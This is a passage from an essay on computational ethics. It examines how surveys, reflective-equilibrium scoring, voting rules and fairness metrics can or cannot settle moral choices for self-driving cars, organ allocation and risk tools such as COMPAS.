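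Other critics appeal to human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life and forbids discrimination in securing it. In an ordinary accident, an old person and a child may each have some chance of surviving. A car that always hits the older person takes that chance away from older people, and majority approval would not make this lawful. The Convention's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination does not mention age, but it ends with "other status", which could include age. Even a clear legal ban would not fully close Hume's gap, because the existence of a ban is also a fact. Anyone who draws a moral conclusion from it is assuming that the treaty is just or that people ought to obey it.

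Awad, Dsouza and the other Moral Machine researchers agree that policy experts, not referendums, should resolve ethical trade-offs, but they think experts need to know what the public wants. A regulator who overrides a popular preference can then prepare for the reaction and explain the decision. *The Moral Psychology of AI* adds that people will not use a machine if they dislike the principles behind it. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, more people would die because others refused to use them.

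This use of a survey needs only the modest value premise that it is good to get people to adopt safer cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues also suggest using public opinion as a tie-breaker when experts disagree, which requires a more contested premise about who should prevail. The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* objects that how to handle moral disagreement is itself a moral problem, and that a survey does not show why people prefer what they do.

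Paulo and colleagues go further and argue that public preferences are relevant to what the rules should be. They point out that laws change, and that public preferences can legitimately inform those changes as long as the result respects constitutional rights. Harris cannot dismiss a preference just because it conflicts with current law, since someone could reply that the law ought to change. Paulo and colleagues also cite research by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that philosophical expertise protects people's moral judgements from being affected by how cases are worded and ordered.

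The point about philosophers weakens the case for leaving the matter to experts, but if philosophers and the public are both easily swayed, that is a reason to trust both less. Paulo and colleagues also accept that some majorities should not count, for example when a population that is 70% elderly votes to save the elderly, or when a majority wants cars to hit a minority first for dubious reasons. They say that "we need to be able to dismiss their preferences somehow". A defender of public preferences would need a principle for deciding which preferences to dismiss, and the survey does not contain one.

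### What people would judge if they were informed and unbiased

Awad and colleagues suggest one candidate, an idealisation that follows what people would judge without such things as ignorance, excessive emotion and bias. Removing ignorance is mostly a factual matter. But "excessive" emotion is more emotion than someone ought to have, and a bias is an influence that ought not to count. A person who weeps for a dead child may be too upset to judge well, or may understand more clearly than others what is at stake.

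Researchers can avoid imposing their own idea of bias by relying on what respondents say should count, as in Awad and colleagues' kidney example. The Moral Machine's sliders worked similarly for social status. Visitors tended to save high-status people in the dilemmas, but on the sliders they most often chose to treat high and low status equally. The researchers conclude that the choices in the dilemmas may show an implicit bias, and that visitors would be unhappy if a car acted on it.

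This argument is persuasive for social status, which few people would defend as a reason to let someone die. But it assumes that a person's general statements have more authority than their choices in particular cases. Sometimes the choices seem to deserve more authority. Someone may say that only the number of lives matters, then discover when judging a case that they also care about who created the danger.

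A harder problem is that some people might keep an objectionable preference under any conditions. Suppose a well-informed, calm and consistent person still wants cars to save members of their own ethnic group first. A designer can accept the preference or classify it as a bias because of its content. The second option is surely better, but it requires the designer to make the moral judgement that idealising people's preferences was supposed to provide.

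### Does coherence justify a moral view?

Computational reflective equilibrium is meant to justify a result by how well principles and judgements fit together after revision. But a bad moral view can be coherent. A community that believes women should be subordinate to men can adjust its principles and judgements until they fit perfectly. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that making beliefs cohere adds no support unless some of them were credible to begin with.

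Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that it starts from considered judgements, which deserve some initial trust. They can add that the wide version also tests those judgements against rival theories and evidence. Both replies are reasonable, but the claim that the judgements deserve initial trust is a value premise, and the result may depend on whose judgements are trusted.

The program by Beisbart, Betz and Brun shows this dependence, because it scores each result partly by its faithfulness to the initial commitments. Most runs reached the highest score possible for their own starting point, but runs with different starting points may still have reached different views.

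Suppose Anna initially judges that cars should always save the younger person, and Ben that they should ignore age. Each has a principle that fits their own judgement perfectly, so both views score 1 for account. Suppose both also score 0.8 for systematicity. Keeping one's initial view scores 1 for faithfulness, and switching to the other view scores 0. These scores are invented, but with the weights that Beisbart and colleagues used, Anna's own view scores 0.89 for her (0.35 + 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.10) and Ben's scores 0.79. For Ben, the scores are reversed. Both are in equilibrium, yet they disagree about Germany's ban on using age.

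Suppose that Ben's principle is simpler than Anna's and scores 1 for systematicity. Ben's view then scores 0.90 for Anna, slightly more than her own, so by this standard she should change her mind. But if the weights were 0.35 for account, 0.45 for systematicity and 0.20 for faithfulness, her own view would score 0.91 and Ben's 0.80, so she should keep hers. Whoever sets the weights has to decide how much simplicity matters compared with staying faithful to one's first convictions.

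Even with the original weights, a program that revises principles and judgements in turn would leave Anna's position unchanged. Adopting Ben's principle while keeping her old judgements would lower her score to 0.65, so the program would reject that change and never reach the better position.

Savulescu and colleagues defend a less formal version for public policy. In their version, policymakers look for coherence between public attitudes, behaviour and competing ethical principles, and give public attitudes more weight where there is reasonable moral disagreement than where ethicists agree. A preference for one's own ethnic group gets no weight, because moral theories broadly agree that people have equal standing. But the theories interpret equal standing differently. If a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, utilitarians would divert it, and some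 philosophers who believe in strict duties would not. A strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six people a 50% chance of surviving.

Public attitudes could help choose among such answers. But someone must first decide which disagreements are reasonable, and views on this change. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that people may one day consider the preference for humans over animals a prejudice, although it was the strongest preference in the Moral Machine data and the German rules endorse it.

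### Explaining intuitions away

Psychology might help by showing which intuitions to reject. In a 1974 article that Savulescu and colleagues quote, Peter Singer suggested that our particular moral judgements probably derive from discarded religions, "warped views of sex" and customs that once helped groups to survive. Singer concluded that it would be best to forget these judgements and rely on moral theory.

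The psychologist Joshua Greene later developed an experimental version of this argument. Most people would divert a trolley from five people towards one, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it, though both acts sacrifice one life to save five. In a 2001 brain-imaging study, Greene and colleagues found that dilemmas like the footbridge case engaged brain areas associated with emotion more strongly than dilemmas like the first case. Greene later argued that our resistance to pushing is partly an automatic reaction to using physical force on someone at close range. In his view, the use of such force seems morally irrelevant, so we should give the reaction less weight, which favours judging acts by their consequences.

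Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain data give this argument no real support, because it depends on the claim that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, which did not come from the data. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene accepted that the argument needs a value premise, but maintained that scientific findings and a modest, widely shared value premise can together lead to a surprising conclusion.

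Berker is right about the logic, but Greene's reply shows why experiments can still matter. When Bigman and Gray changed the wording of their equality option, support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Nearly everyone would agree that the wording of a questionnaire does not affect who ought to live. Given that premise, the finding is a good reason to distrust the original percentages.

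More ambitious debunking arguments need more controversial premises. Suppose people prefer to save children because evolution favoured those who protected their young. This discredits the preference only if such an origin gives us no reason to trust it. The preference for saving more lives presumably has an evolutionary history too, so anyone who rejects the first preference but keeps the second must explain the difference. Rejecting a preference also leaves open what should replace it. A designer who drops the preference for the young could toss a coin, ignore age or save whoever has the best chance of surviving, and the preference's origin gives no reason to choose one of these over the others.

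### What would count as an answer?

How much Hume's gap matters depends partly on what makes a moral judgement true, which is a question for metaethics. Relativists hold that a moral judgement's truth depends on the beliefs, traditions or practices of an individual or group. If they are right, facts about Germans could come close to settling what is right in Germany, and a good survey would be strong evidence. Paulo and colleagues say that relativism would be more compatible with giving weight to public preferences. They cite the philosopher Thomas Pölzler, who argues that relativism's main rival, the view that a single morality applies to everyone, is more controversial than people commonly think.

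A relativist still has to say which group and which of its attitudes count. The Moral Machine experiment sorted countries into three clusters and found that the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which covers much of Asia, than in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. Cars might therefore need different instructions in each cluster. Thirteen quick choices on a website reflect only a small part of a society's morality. German traditions and practices also include the constitution, the courts and the Commission's own rules, so a relativist could consistently side with the Commission against the survey.

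Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever the right procedure of reasoning would produce. On this view, raw survey answers prove little, and the judgements of informed and unbiased people are better evidence of what is right. John Rawls, for example, asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Someone who did not know their age might agree to favour the young, because everyone is young before they are old and this could give people a better chance of a full life. Someone else might insist on equal protection at every age.

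Spizzirri objects that constructivists disagree about what the procedure produces, and that behavioural data cannot determine whose version is correct. This is a good objection to learning the procedure from data. But constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard defend their procedures with arguments about what rational agents must accept, and do not expect to derive them from people's behaviour. For them, the inability of data to settle the disagreement is a reason to argue about the procedure before using it.

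Realists believe that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Harris's comparison with the flat earth is most convincing on this view. A realist can still use a survey, but only as testimony, whose value depends on how reliable the respondents are. Spizzirri concedes that if realism is true, aligning AI with morality becomes a problem of estimation, but adds that we would not know when an estimate was correct.

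Collecting more answers may not help. Suppose that 10,001 people each answer a yes-or-no moral question independently, and each has a 51% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each person has a 49% chance instead, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. A larger survey makes the majority more likely to be right in the first case and less likely in the second. To know which case they are in, realists would need a way to check the answers other than asking more people. Real respondents are not independent, since they share cultures and prejudices, but the same difficulty remains.

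## What has to be decided before a model of moral judgement can be built?

The people who design a survey of moral judgements make several moral choices before anyone answers it. They decide what the problem is, which options people may choose between, which features of a case to show and whose judgements to collect. Anyone who builds a model from the answers also has to decide whose interests matter and what would count as a correct result.

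### Framing the problem

One can treat a shortage of kidneys as a problem of recruiting donors, preventing kidney disease or ranking the people waiting. Only the last leads to a survey about which patient should get a kidney. Such surveys usually show two patients and require respondents to pick one, so someone who would rather toss a coin cannot say so.

The options a study offers can reverse its result. In Bigman and Gray's *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the reversal was even sharper for gender than for age. When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. A model would learn to save women from the first set of answers but to ignore gender from the second.

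An open question about which features matter also presupposes that some do. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (2022), Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 525 UK residents which features of COVID-19 patients should count when there are too few ventilators. Ten people refused to name any, and five of them said that picking features at all was unfair or discriminatory. A ranking of features cannot record this objection to the question itself.

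A more radical change is to stop asking people to compare patients. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons confuse means with ends. They instead had people compare results for the whole US heart transplant system, such as how many patients survive a year on the waiting list and how far donor hearts travel. A program then searched for a policy that would produce the results people preferred. This is an improvement if only results matter. But someone may believe that the person who has waited longest has a claim to the next heart, whatever the effect on overall results, and comparing those results gives them no way to express that belief.

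### A kidney exchange that follows survey answers

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues took the process from choosing features to simulating transplants. They first asked 100 online workers to name four patient features that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the replies into categories and discarded features that the US system already used, such as medical compatibility.

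| Feature | People who said it should count | People who said it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that depends on behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, such as the outlook for a cancer | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future, including life expectancy | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

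They kept the three features mentioned most often, because mentions dropped sharply after the third, general health, and gave each feature two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or a skin cancer in remission. These values make eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs, and another 289 people judged every pair.

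They turned these choices into weights by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. Among patients with no other health problem, a 30-year-old light drinker has a score of 1, which fixes the scale, a 30-year-old heavy drinker scores 0.103, and a 70-year-old light drinker scores 0.070. The model predicts that about 60% of people would choose the 30-year-old heavy drinker over the 70-year-old light drinker (0.103 / 0.173).

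The program uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the three features. Then, from the solutions with that many transplants, it chooses the one whose recipients have the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores override the number of transplants because they had not asked anyone whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another.

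Suppose the heavy drinker and the 70-year-old both have blood type B and donors with type A. Only one other pair in the pool can help them, a patient with type A whose donor has type B. Either of them can swap with that pair, but not both. The ordinary program may pick either, depending on the details of its code, while the adapted program turns a 60–40 division of opinion into a rule that always picks the younger patient.

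The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching with each program. Both programs matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The ordinary program matched every kind of patient at roughly the same rate, but the adapted one matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Nearly all the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. When the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results barely changed.

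The order of the patients matters a great deal, but the exact weights hardly matter. Measuring the weights more precisely would do little for this program unless it changed the order, whereas adding or removing a feature could easily change the order. Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights in a real exchange. They say that would require medical experts, patients, donors and hospital staff to take part.

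### Should dependents count?

The number of dependents came fourth in the first survey, so it was dropped. That could change who gets a kidney. In an invented example, patient A would gain 20 years of life from a transplant and has no dependents, while patient B would gain 15 years and has two. At one point per year and three per dependent, B scores 21 and A scores 20, so B gets the kidney. If dependents don't count, A gets it, with 20 points to B's 15.

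No data on outcomes can show which set of features is right, although medical records might show that the estimates of 20 and 15 years are wrong, and other research might show how badly children do after losing a parent. Suppose B gets the kidney, lives for 15 years and raises two children. People who count dependents will say that the decision went well, people who don't will say that five years of life were lost, and both will be describing the outcome accurately.

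The dispute over counting a patient's dependents is therefore about reasons. In the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, many people wanted to count dependents because the transplant would then help more people, while others thought this would be unfair to patients without children. Health economists similarly disagree about whether to count a treatment's effects on the patient's family. *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* sets out the argument that if the aim is to improve people's health, it is hard to see why an equally real effect on a relative should not count. But *Caring for Carers* describes a case in which this reasoning works against the patient. A treatment would extend an elderly person's life but leave them severely disabled, and the strain of caring for them would permanently damage a relative's health. Adding the two people's health together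 could then mean refusing the treatment. Anyone who counts dependents because they increase the total benefit has to accept this result or explain why a patient's family should count only in the patient's favour.

Official bodies have not agreed on which features of patients are relevant either. According to Chan and colleagues, Australian government guidance favoured people with dependents when two patients would benefit equally from a ventilator. The British Medical Association listed being an essential worker as a relevant feature, but did not list having dependents.

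People who agree that dependents count still have to agree on how to count them. Some interviewees gave priority only to patients whose dependents were young. Another possibility is that all that matters is whether a patient has any dependents. B then gets three points for them in total and scores 18, so A again has the higher score.

Some choices about a model's form are easier to test. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, examines a model of Moral Machine answers whose builders assumed that people's moral weights follow a bell curve around their group's average. Sivill suspects that they chose this mainly for convenience, and warns that the results are meaningful only relative to such assumptions. With enough answers, researchers can check whether a bell curve fits, but they have no similar way to check whether dependents ought to count.

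### How general health can disadvantage poorer patients

Counting general health put poorer patients at a disadvantage in Awad and colleagues' example, although it seems a safer feature because it sounds purely medical. In Chan and colleagues' open survey, 73% of people said it should count.

Imagine that 100 kidneys are available for 200 candidates, half of them poor. Of the 100 poor candidates, 60 have another serious illness, compared with 40 of the 100 better-off ones. A program that puts healthier candidates first will give kidneys to 40 poor people and 60 better-off people, even though it contains no information about income.

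Researchers can use a computational audit to compare the rule's results for different groups, find the gap of 20 percentage points and trace it to the health feature. They could also estimate how many years of life would be lost by closing the gap. If healthier recipients gain 12 years each and the others gain eight, the rule produces 1,200 years of life. A lottery would give poor and better-off candidates the same chance but produce only about 1,000.

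The audit can't determine whether equal access is worth 200 years of life, or even whether the rule discriminates. All the healthier candidates got a kidney, whether they were poor or not, so the rule is fair if fairness means treating equally healthy people alike, but unfair if it means giving poor people the same chance as everyone else. The auditors also had to choose to compare people by income and decide how far to follow the effects. Awad and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the disadvantage could spread to employment if untreated kidney failure makes it harder to get a job.

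Some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees thought obesity might affect how well a transplant works but hesitated to count it when it resulted from poverty or genetics. Drinking raises the same difficulty. Freedman and colleagues classed it as health-related behaviour that people can potentially control, but someone who regards addiction as an illness might put it under general health. They also left race out of the patient descriptions, so the program could not learn to use it directly. They acknowledge that subtler forms of bias are still possible, and considering general health could plausibly introduce one.

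### Whose interests count?

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Any model that weighs interests needs this as an input. In a simple version, the value of an action is

V = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₙuₙ

where u is how much each individual gains or loses and s is how much that individual's gains and losses count.

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) discusses robots that manage livestock, which some farms already use. Suppose such a robot could pack 200 hens more tightly, and that people would gain 10 units of well-being in total while each hen would lose 0.1, a total loss of 20. If people's well-being has a weight of 1 and hens' has a weight of 0, the net change is +10 and the robot should go ahead. If both have a weight of 1, the net change is −10 and it should not. If hens' well-being has a weight of 0.5, the gains and losses balance. Biologists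 can help estimate how much a hen suffers, though they have not settled whether some animals, such as fish, suffer at all. But such estimates do not determine how much an animal's suffering should count against people's gains. Leaving the hens out of the calculation has the same effect as giving them a weight of 0, so it is not a neutral default.

Future people raise an additional problem because nobody can consult them. Baum cites a study that found a self-driving car's energy use per mile can vary by 13% depending on its programming. A car that learns only from its passengers may drive fast and leave the pollution to others, including people not yet born. Present people could speak for future ones, but someone would have to choose the representatives, and present people disagree widely about how much the future matters. In a review of 41 studies cited by Baum, people's discount rates for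 future gains and losses ranged from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless.

Pregnancy shows how a survey can hide a question about moral status. When Chan and colleagues asked a second sample of 505 people to rate 30 features, pregnancy was among the three that counted most in favour of getting a ventilator. Some respondents may have considered the fetus a second patient, while others may have thought only of what the woman would lose. The ratings don't distinguish these views, but anyone building a model to maximise lives saved has to count a pregnant patient as either one life or two.

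Having moral status is different from having a say. A cow has interests but no opinion about farm policy, and adults who answer a survey can give weight to children who do not take part. In the Moral Machine, visitors judged cases in which pets could be among the victims. The visitors decided how much the pets counted, and the result was still controversial. One transport researcher complained to Scientific American, in *Survey Polls the World*, that people put dogs ahead of criminals.

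Baum notes that designers who directly program a moral theory face the same question. A rule to maximise welfare is incomplete until someone specifies whose welfare it covers.

### Can researchers learn the features too?

Perhaps researchers could leave these choices to the public as well. Freedman and colleagues did this for features, to limit their own influence. Asking 100 people may turn up something that a small research team has missed, and their replies give critics a record to examine.

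But it still left choices to the researchers. Their instructions gave age as an example, which they accept probably led more people to name it. They also decided to keep only three features, although all eight in the table pass their stated test that more people should favour a feature than oppose it. That decision excluded dependents, which 18 people favoured and five opposed.

An open question also measures what comes to mind, which may differ from what people accept on reflection. Only 3% of Chan and colleagues' first sample mentioned pregnancy, which did well when the second sample saw it in a list. A cut-off based on mentions would have removed it. Freedman and colleagues similarly suspect that more of their participants would have accepted criminal record as a relevant feature if asked about it directly.

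Better surveys, such as ones that combine open questions with long lists, could fix much of this. But they would still rest on the premise that a feature may count if enough people say so. In the UK, 81% of the first sample named age as relevant to who gets a ventilator, while the British Medical Association's guidance rules it out. The conflict may be partly a matter of wording, since most of those who explained their answer gave medical reasons such as life expectancy. Where the public and doctors disagree on substance, more survey data will not show who is right.

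Researchers also have to decide whom to ask. Freedman and colleagues find this unclear even for allocating kidneys, since medical training does not seem especially useful for judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children. Baum points out that putting the question to a vote would first require someone to settle "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". In the United States, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum argues that designers cannot avoid this problem by letting an AI system work out whose views to include, because the answer depends on whose views it starts with.

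Researchers could also learn features from past decisions. Awad and colleagues suggest running a learning algorithm on records of who received intensive care, to find factors that influenced doctors but aren't in any official rule. These factors might be sensible criteria that nobody had written down, or they might be prejudices. Awad and colleagues say that ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public, would have to decide which.

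### What counts as a correct answer?

The heart transplant study shows how good a result can look once these choices have been made. Zilberstein and colleagues chose six objectives with the help of clinical experts: years of life gained, survival on the waiting list, the share of waiting patients who get a heart, that share among patients from disadvantaged communities, that share among patients who are biologically hard to match, and the distance hearts travel. They then recruited 26 people from academic communities, who each made about 40 comparisons. The average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.09 for patients from disadvantaged communities.

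In simulations based on real records from 2019, the policy they built from these weights achieved 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for the current US policy. This suggests that the current policy serves these objectives poorly. But the score is calculated from the six objectives and their weights, so it cannot show that they are the right ones. A larger and more varied group would probably have produced different weights, but for the same six objectives, which the researchers and clinicians had picked. Adding a seventh, such as the number of children who keep a parent, could have changed which policy scored best.

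One could judge an organ allocation program by the number of transplants, the years of life gained or how often it agrees with the public. A program designed to meet one of these standards will tend to do well on it. Comparing the programs' results will not show which standard to use, because the comparison needs a standard too.

A model's output can still give people a good reason to reconsider a rule. Someone who approved of putting healthier patients first may change their mind on learning that only 40 of the 100 kidneys went to poor patients. But that result counts against the rule only if they already think, or come to think, that poor patients should have had a better chance.

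## Can a calculation settle conflicts between values or between people?

People who agree about which features of a case matter can still rank the options differently. A program that acts for all of them has to combine their rankings into one decision, a step called aggregation. Majority votes, the obvious method, can contradict each other.

Suppose 99 people are asked which patients should get priority for a kidney: those who have waited longest, those who would gain the most years of life, or those who are sickest. They split into three groups of 33.

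| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longest wait | Most years | Sickest |
| 2 | Most years | Sickest | Longest wait |
| 3 | Sickest | Longest wait | Most years |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer "longest wait" to "most years", a majority of 66 to 33. Groups 1 and 2 prefer "most years" to "sickest", and groups 2 and 3 prefer "sickest" to "longest wait", both by the same margin. Each policy loses to one of the others, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent.

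If these people vote on two of the policies and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the result. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. A better survey would not remove the paradox, because nobody in the example has made a mistake.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of some options into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that such a rule might have to meet:

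1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a collective ranking, perhaps with ties but never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.
5. The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

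Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second, as the kidney example shows. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each person ranks it, fails the fifth. In the encyclopedia's example, three voters rank four options, and B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the voter who likes A best moves B from second place to last, A wins by 10 to 9, although no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

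With only two options, majority voting meets all five conditions of Arrow's theorem. With three or more, a society can still find an acceptable rule if it gives up a condition or uses more information than rankings contain. So the theorem doesn't show that the will of the people is an illusion, though some political scientists have concluded that it is.

One way out is to drop the first condition, because people's preferences often have some structure. Suppose the options are to give a patient's age no weight, some weight or a lot of weight, and that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins.

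Another approach is to collect grades, such as "good" or "terrible", and rank the options by their median grade. This meets versions of all five conditions, but it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". One could also measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Amartya Sen showed that this doesn't help unless those strengths can be compared between people, so that one person's loss can be called bigger than another's gain. Arrow doubted that such comparisons make sense.

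The remaining rules can disagree with each other. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting methods choose three different winners from the same ballots. A Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. An instant run-off first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, with six. Four of C's voters then move to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The results form a cycle, in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The method then ignores the narrowest victory, A's over B, so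 B wins.

### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system to make such choices for a self-driving car. They used 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website to estimate how much weight each visitor gave to each feature of the dilemmas, then averaged the weights across visitors. In an emergency, the car would score each option with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score. The researchers intended this only for cases in which the car cannot avoid the accident and the law does not specify what to do.

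Averaging the models was a shortcut, since a car has no time to run a million of them. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model chose the option that would have won a Borda count among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This tests only the shortcut, not the accuracy of the individual models, each of which was based on only about 14 answers. In simulations with invented voters, 30 answers per voter were enough to find the right winner 84% of the time, and 100 answers 92%.

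Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that almost any common voting rule would choose the same option from their averaged model. The choice of rule can still matter in practice, because the averaged model has a single set of weights and treats all disagreement as random variation around them. Such a model cannot produce the kidney cycle or the disagreement over the 23 ballots. If each kidney group gives its first choice two points and its second choice one, all three policies average one point. Averaging therefore makes the society look indifferent between the policies, even though everyone in it prefers some to others.

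A follow-up, *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), defined the best option differently, by what a majority prefers, and arrived at the same option. It concludes that this agreement justifies the choice. The agreement gives some reason to trust the voting rule, but the two definitions would agree just as well if the weights were prejudiced. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves wonder whether gender and profession should have been among the features.

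Averaging also gives some people more influence than others. The model assumes that everyone's answers are equally random, so it assigns larger weights to a person who answers consistently than to one who wavers, and larger weights affect the average more. Perhaps people with settled views should have more say, but that would have to be argued for.

### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how this kind of averaging treats minorities. They imagined a population of two groups whose members all think alike, and represented each group's weights as an arrow of fixed length. The angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. At 90° they disagree about half of all pairs of options, and at 180° about all of them. The average is an arrow between the two, closer to the majority's. When the groups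 disagree, the share of cases in which the minority gets its way is

share = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

Suppose the minority is 30% of the population. If the two groups' arrows are 90° apart, the average is 23.2° from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 26% of disputes. If the arrows are 150° apart, the average is 18.8° from the majority's, and the minority wins 13%. The minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the angle between the arrows increases.

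The result is worse if people answer strategically. The majority can exaggerate its views just enough to bring the average back to what it wants, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the two groups stop adjusting their answers in response to each other, the majority wins every dispute. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate, but in this two-group model the majority then wins every dispute even if everyone is honest.

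If we chose one person at random and followed their preferences, nobody would gain by lying about their own, and a 30% minority would win 30% of disputes on average. But few people would want a randomly chosen stranger to choose the ethical rules for every car on the road.

Real groups are less uniform than these, so we should not rely too heavily on the exact percentages. The analysis still gives a good reason to check who loses before averaging weights. But it can't show that a minority should win in proportion to its size. Proportionality seems fair if the minority wants cars to protect pedestrians more, but not if it wants them to hit foreigners first.

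### Two standards of fairness

Standards that a single person accepts can also conflict. For example, a tool might flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. One might want its flags to be equally reliable for every group, so that the same share of flagged people go on to reoffend (the tool's precision). One might also want people who do not reoffend to have the same chance of being wrongly flagged in every group (its false positive rate).

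Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and that 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second reoffend. In both groups, the tool has a precision of 0.8 and flags 80% of the people who reoffend (a true positive rate of 0.8).

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| All people flagged | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
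| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An innocent person in group 1 is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group 2. The general formula follows from the same steps. If a fraction p of a group reoffends, the tool correctly flags a fraction TPR × p of the group, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the fraction who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives

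false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group 1 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group 2. If precision and the true positive rate are equal across groups but p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool makes no false positives. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016.

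Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that some US courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its higher-risk ratings were about equally accurate for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with such a rating did reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct. Overall, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a program whose higher-risk ratings were about equally accurate for both groups was likely to have unequal false positive rates.

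Better methods could reduce the conflict. A more accurate tool would make fewer errors of every kind, and better records might change the base rates, since arrests partly depend on where the police are looking. But as long as prediction is imperfect and the base rates differ, someone has to choose which measures to equalize. In the example, the tool could bring group 1's false positive rate down to 5% while keeping its precision at 0.8, but it would then flag only 20% of the group's reoffenders, compared with 80% in group 2. The formula gives the size of this trade-off but doesn't settle whether equal false positive rates justify it.

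Philosophical argument may do more than calculation to settle whether unequal false positive rates are unfair. Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that they are not unfair in themselves, because even a perfectly fair predictor can produce them when groups differ. Someone who thinks innocent people in each group are owed equal protection will disagree with him, even though the formula contains no mistake.

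### Values without a common scale

Awad and colleagues list "balancing conflicting values" as a task of computational ethics. In a kidney exchange, they would do this by adjusting the weights on different features. A weighted sum assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another, but some philosophers deny that suitable weights always exist.

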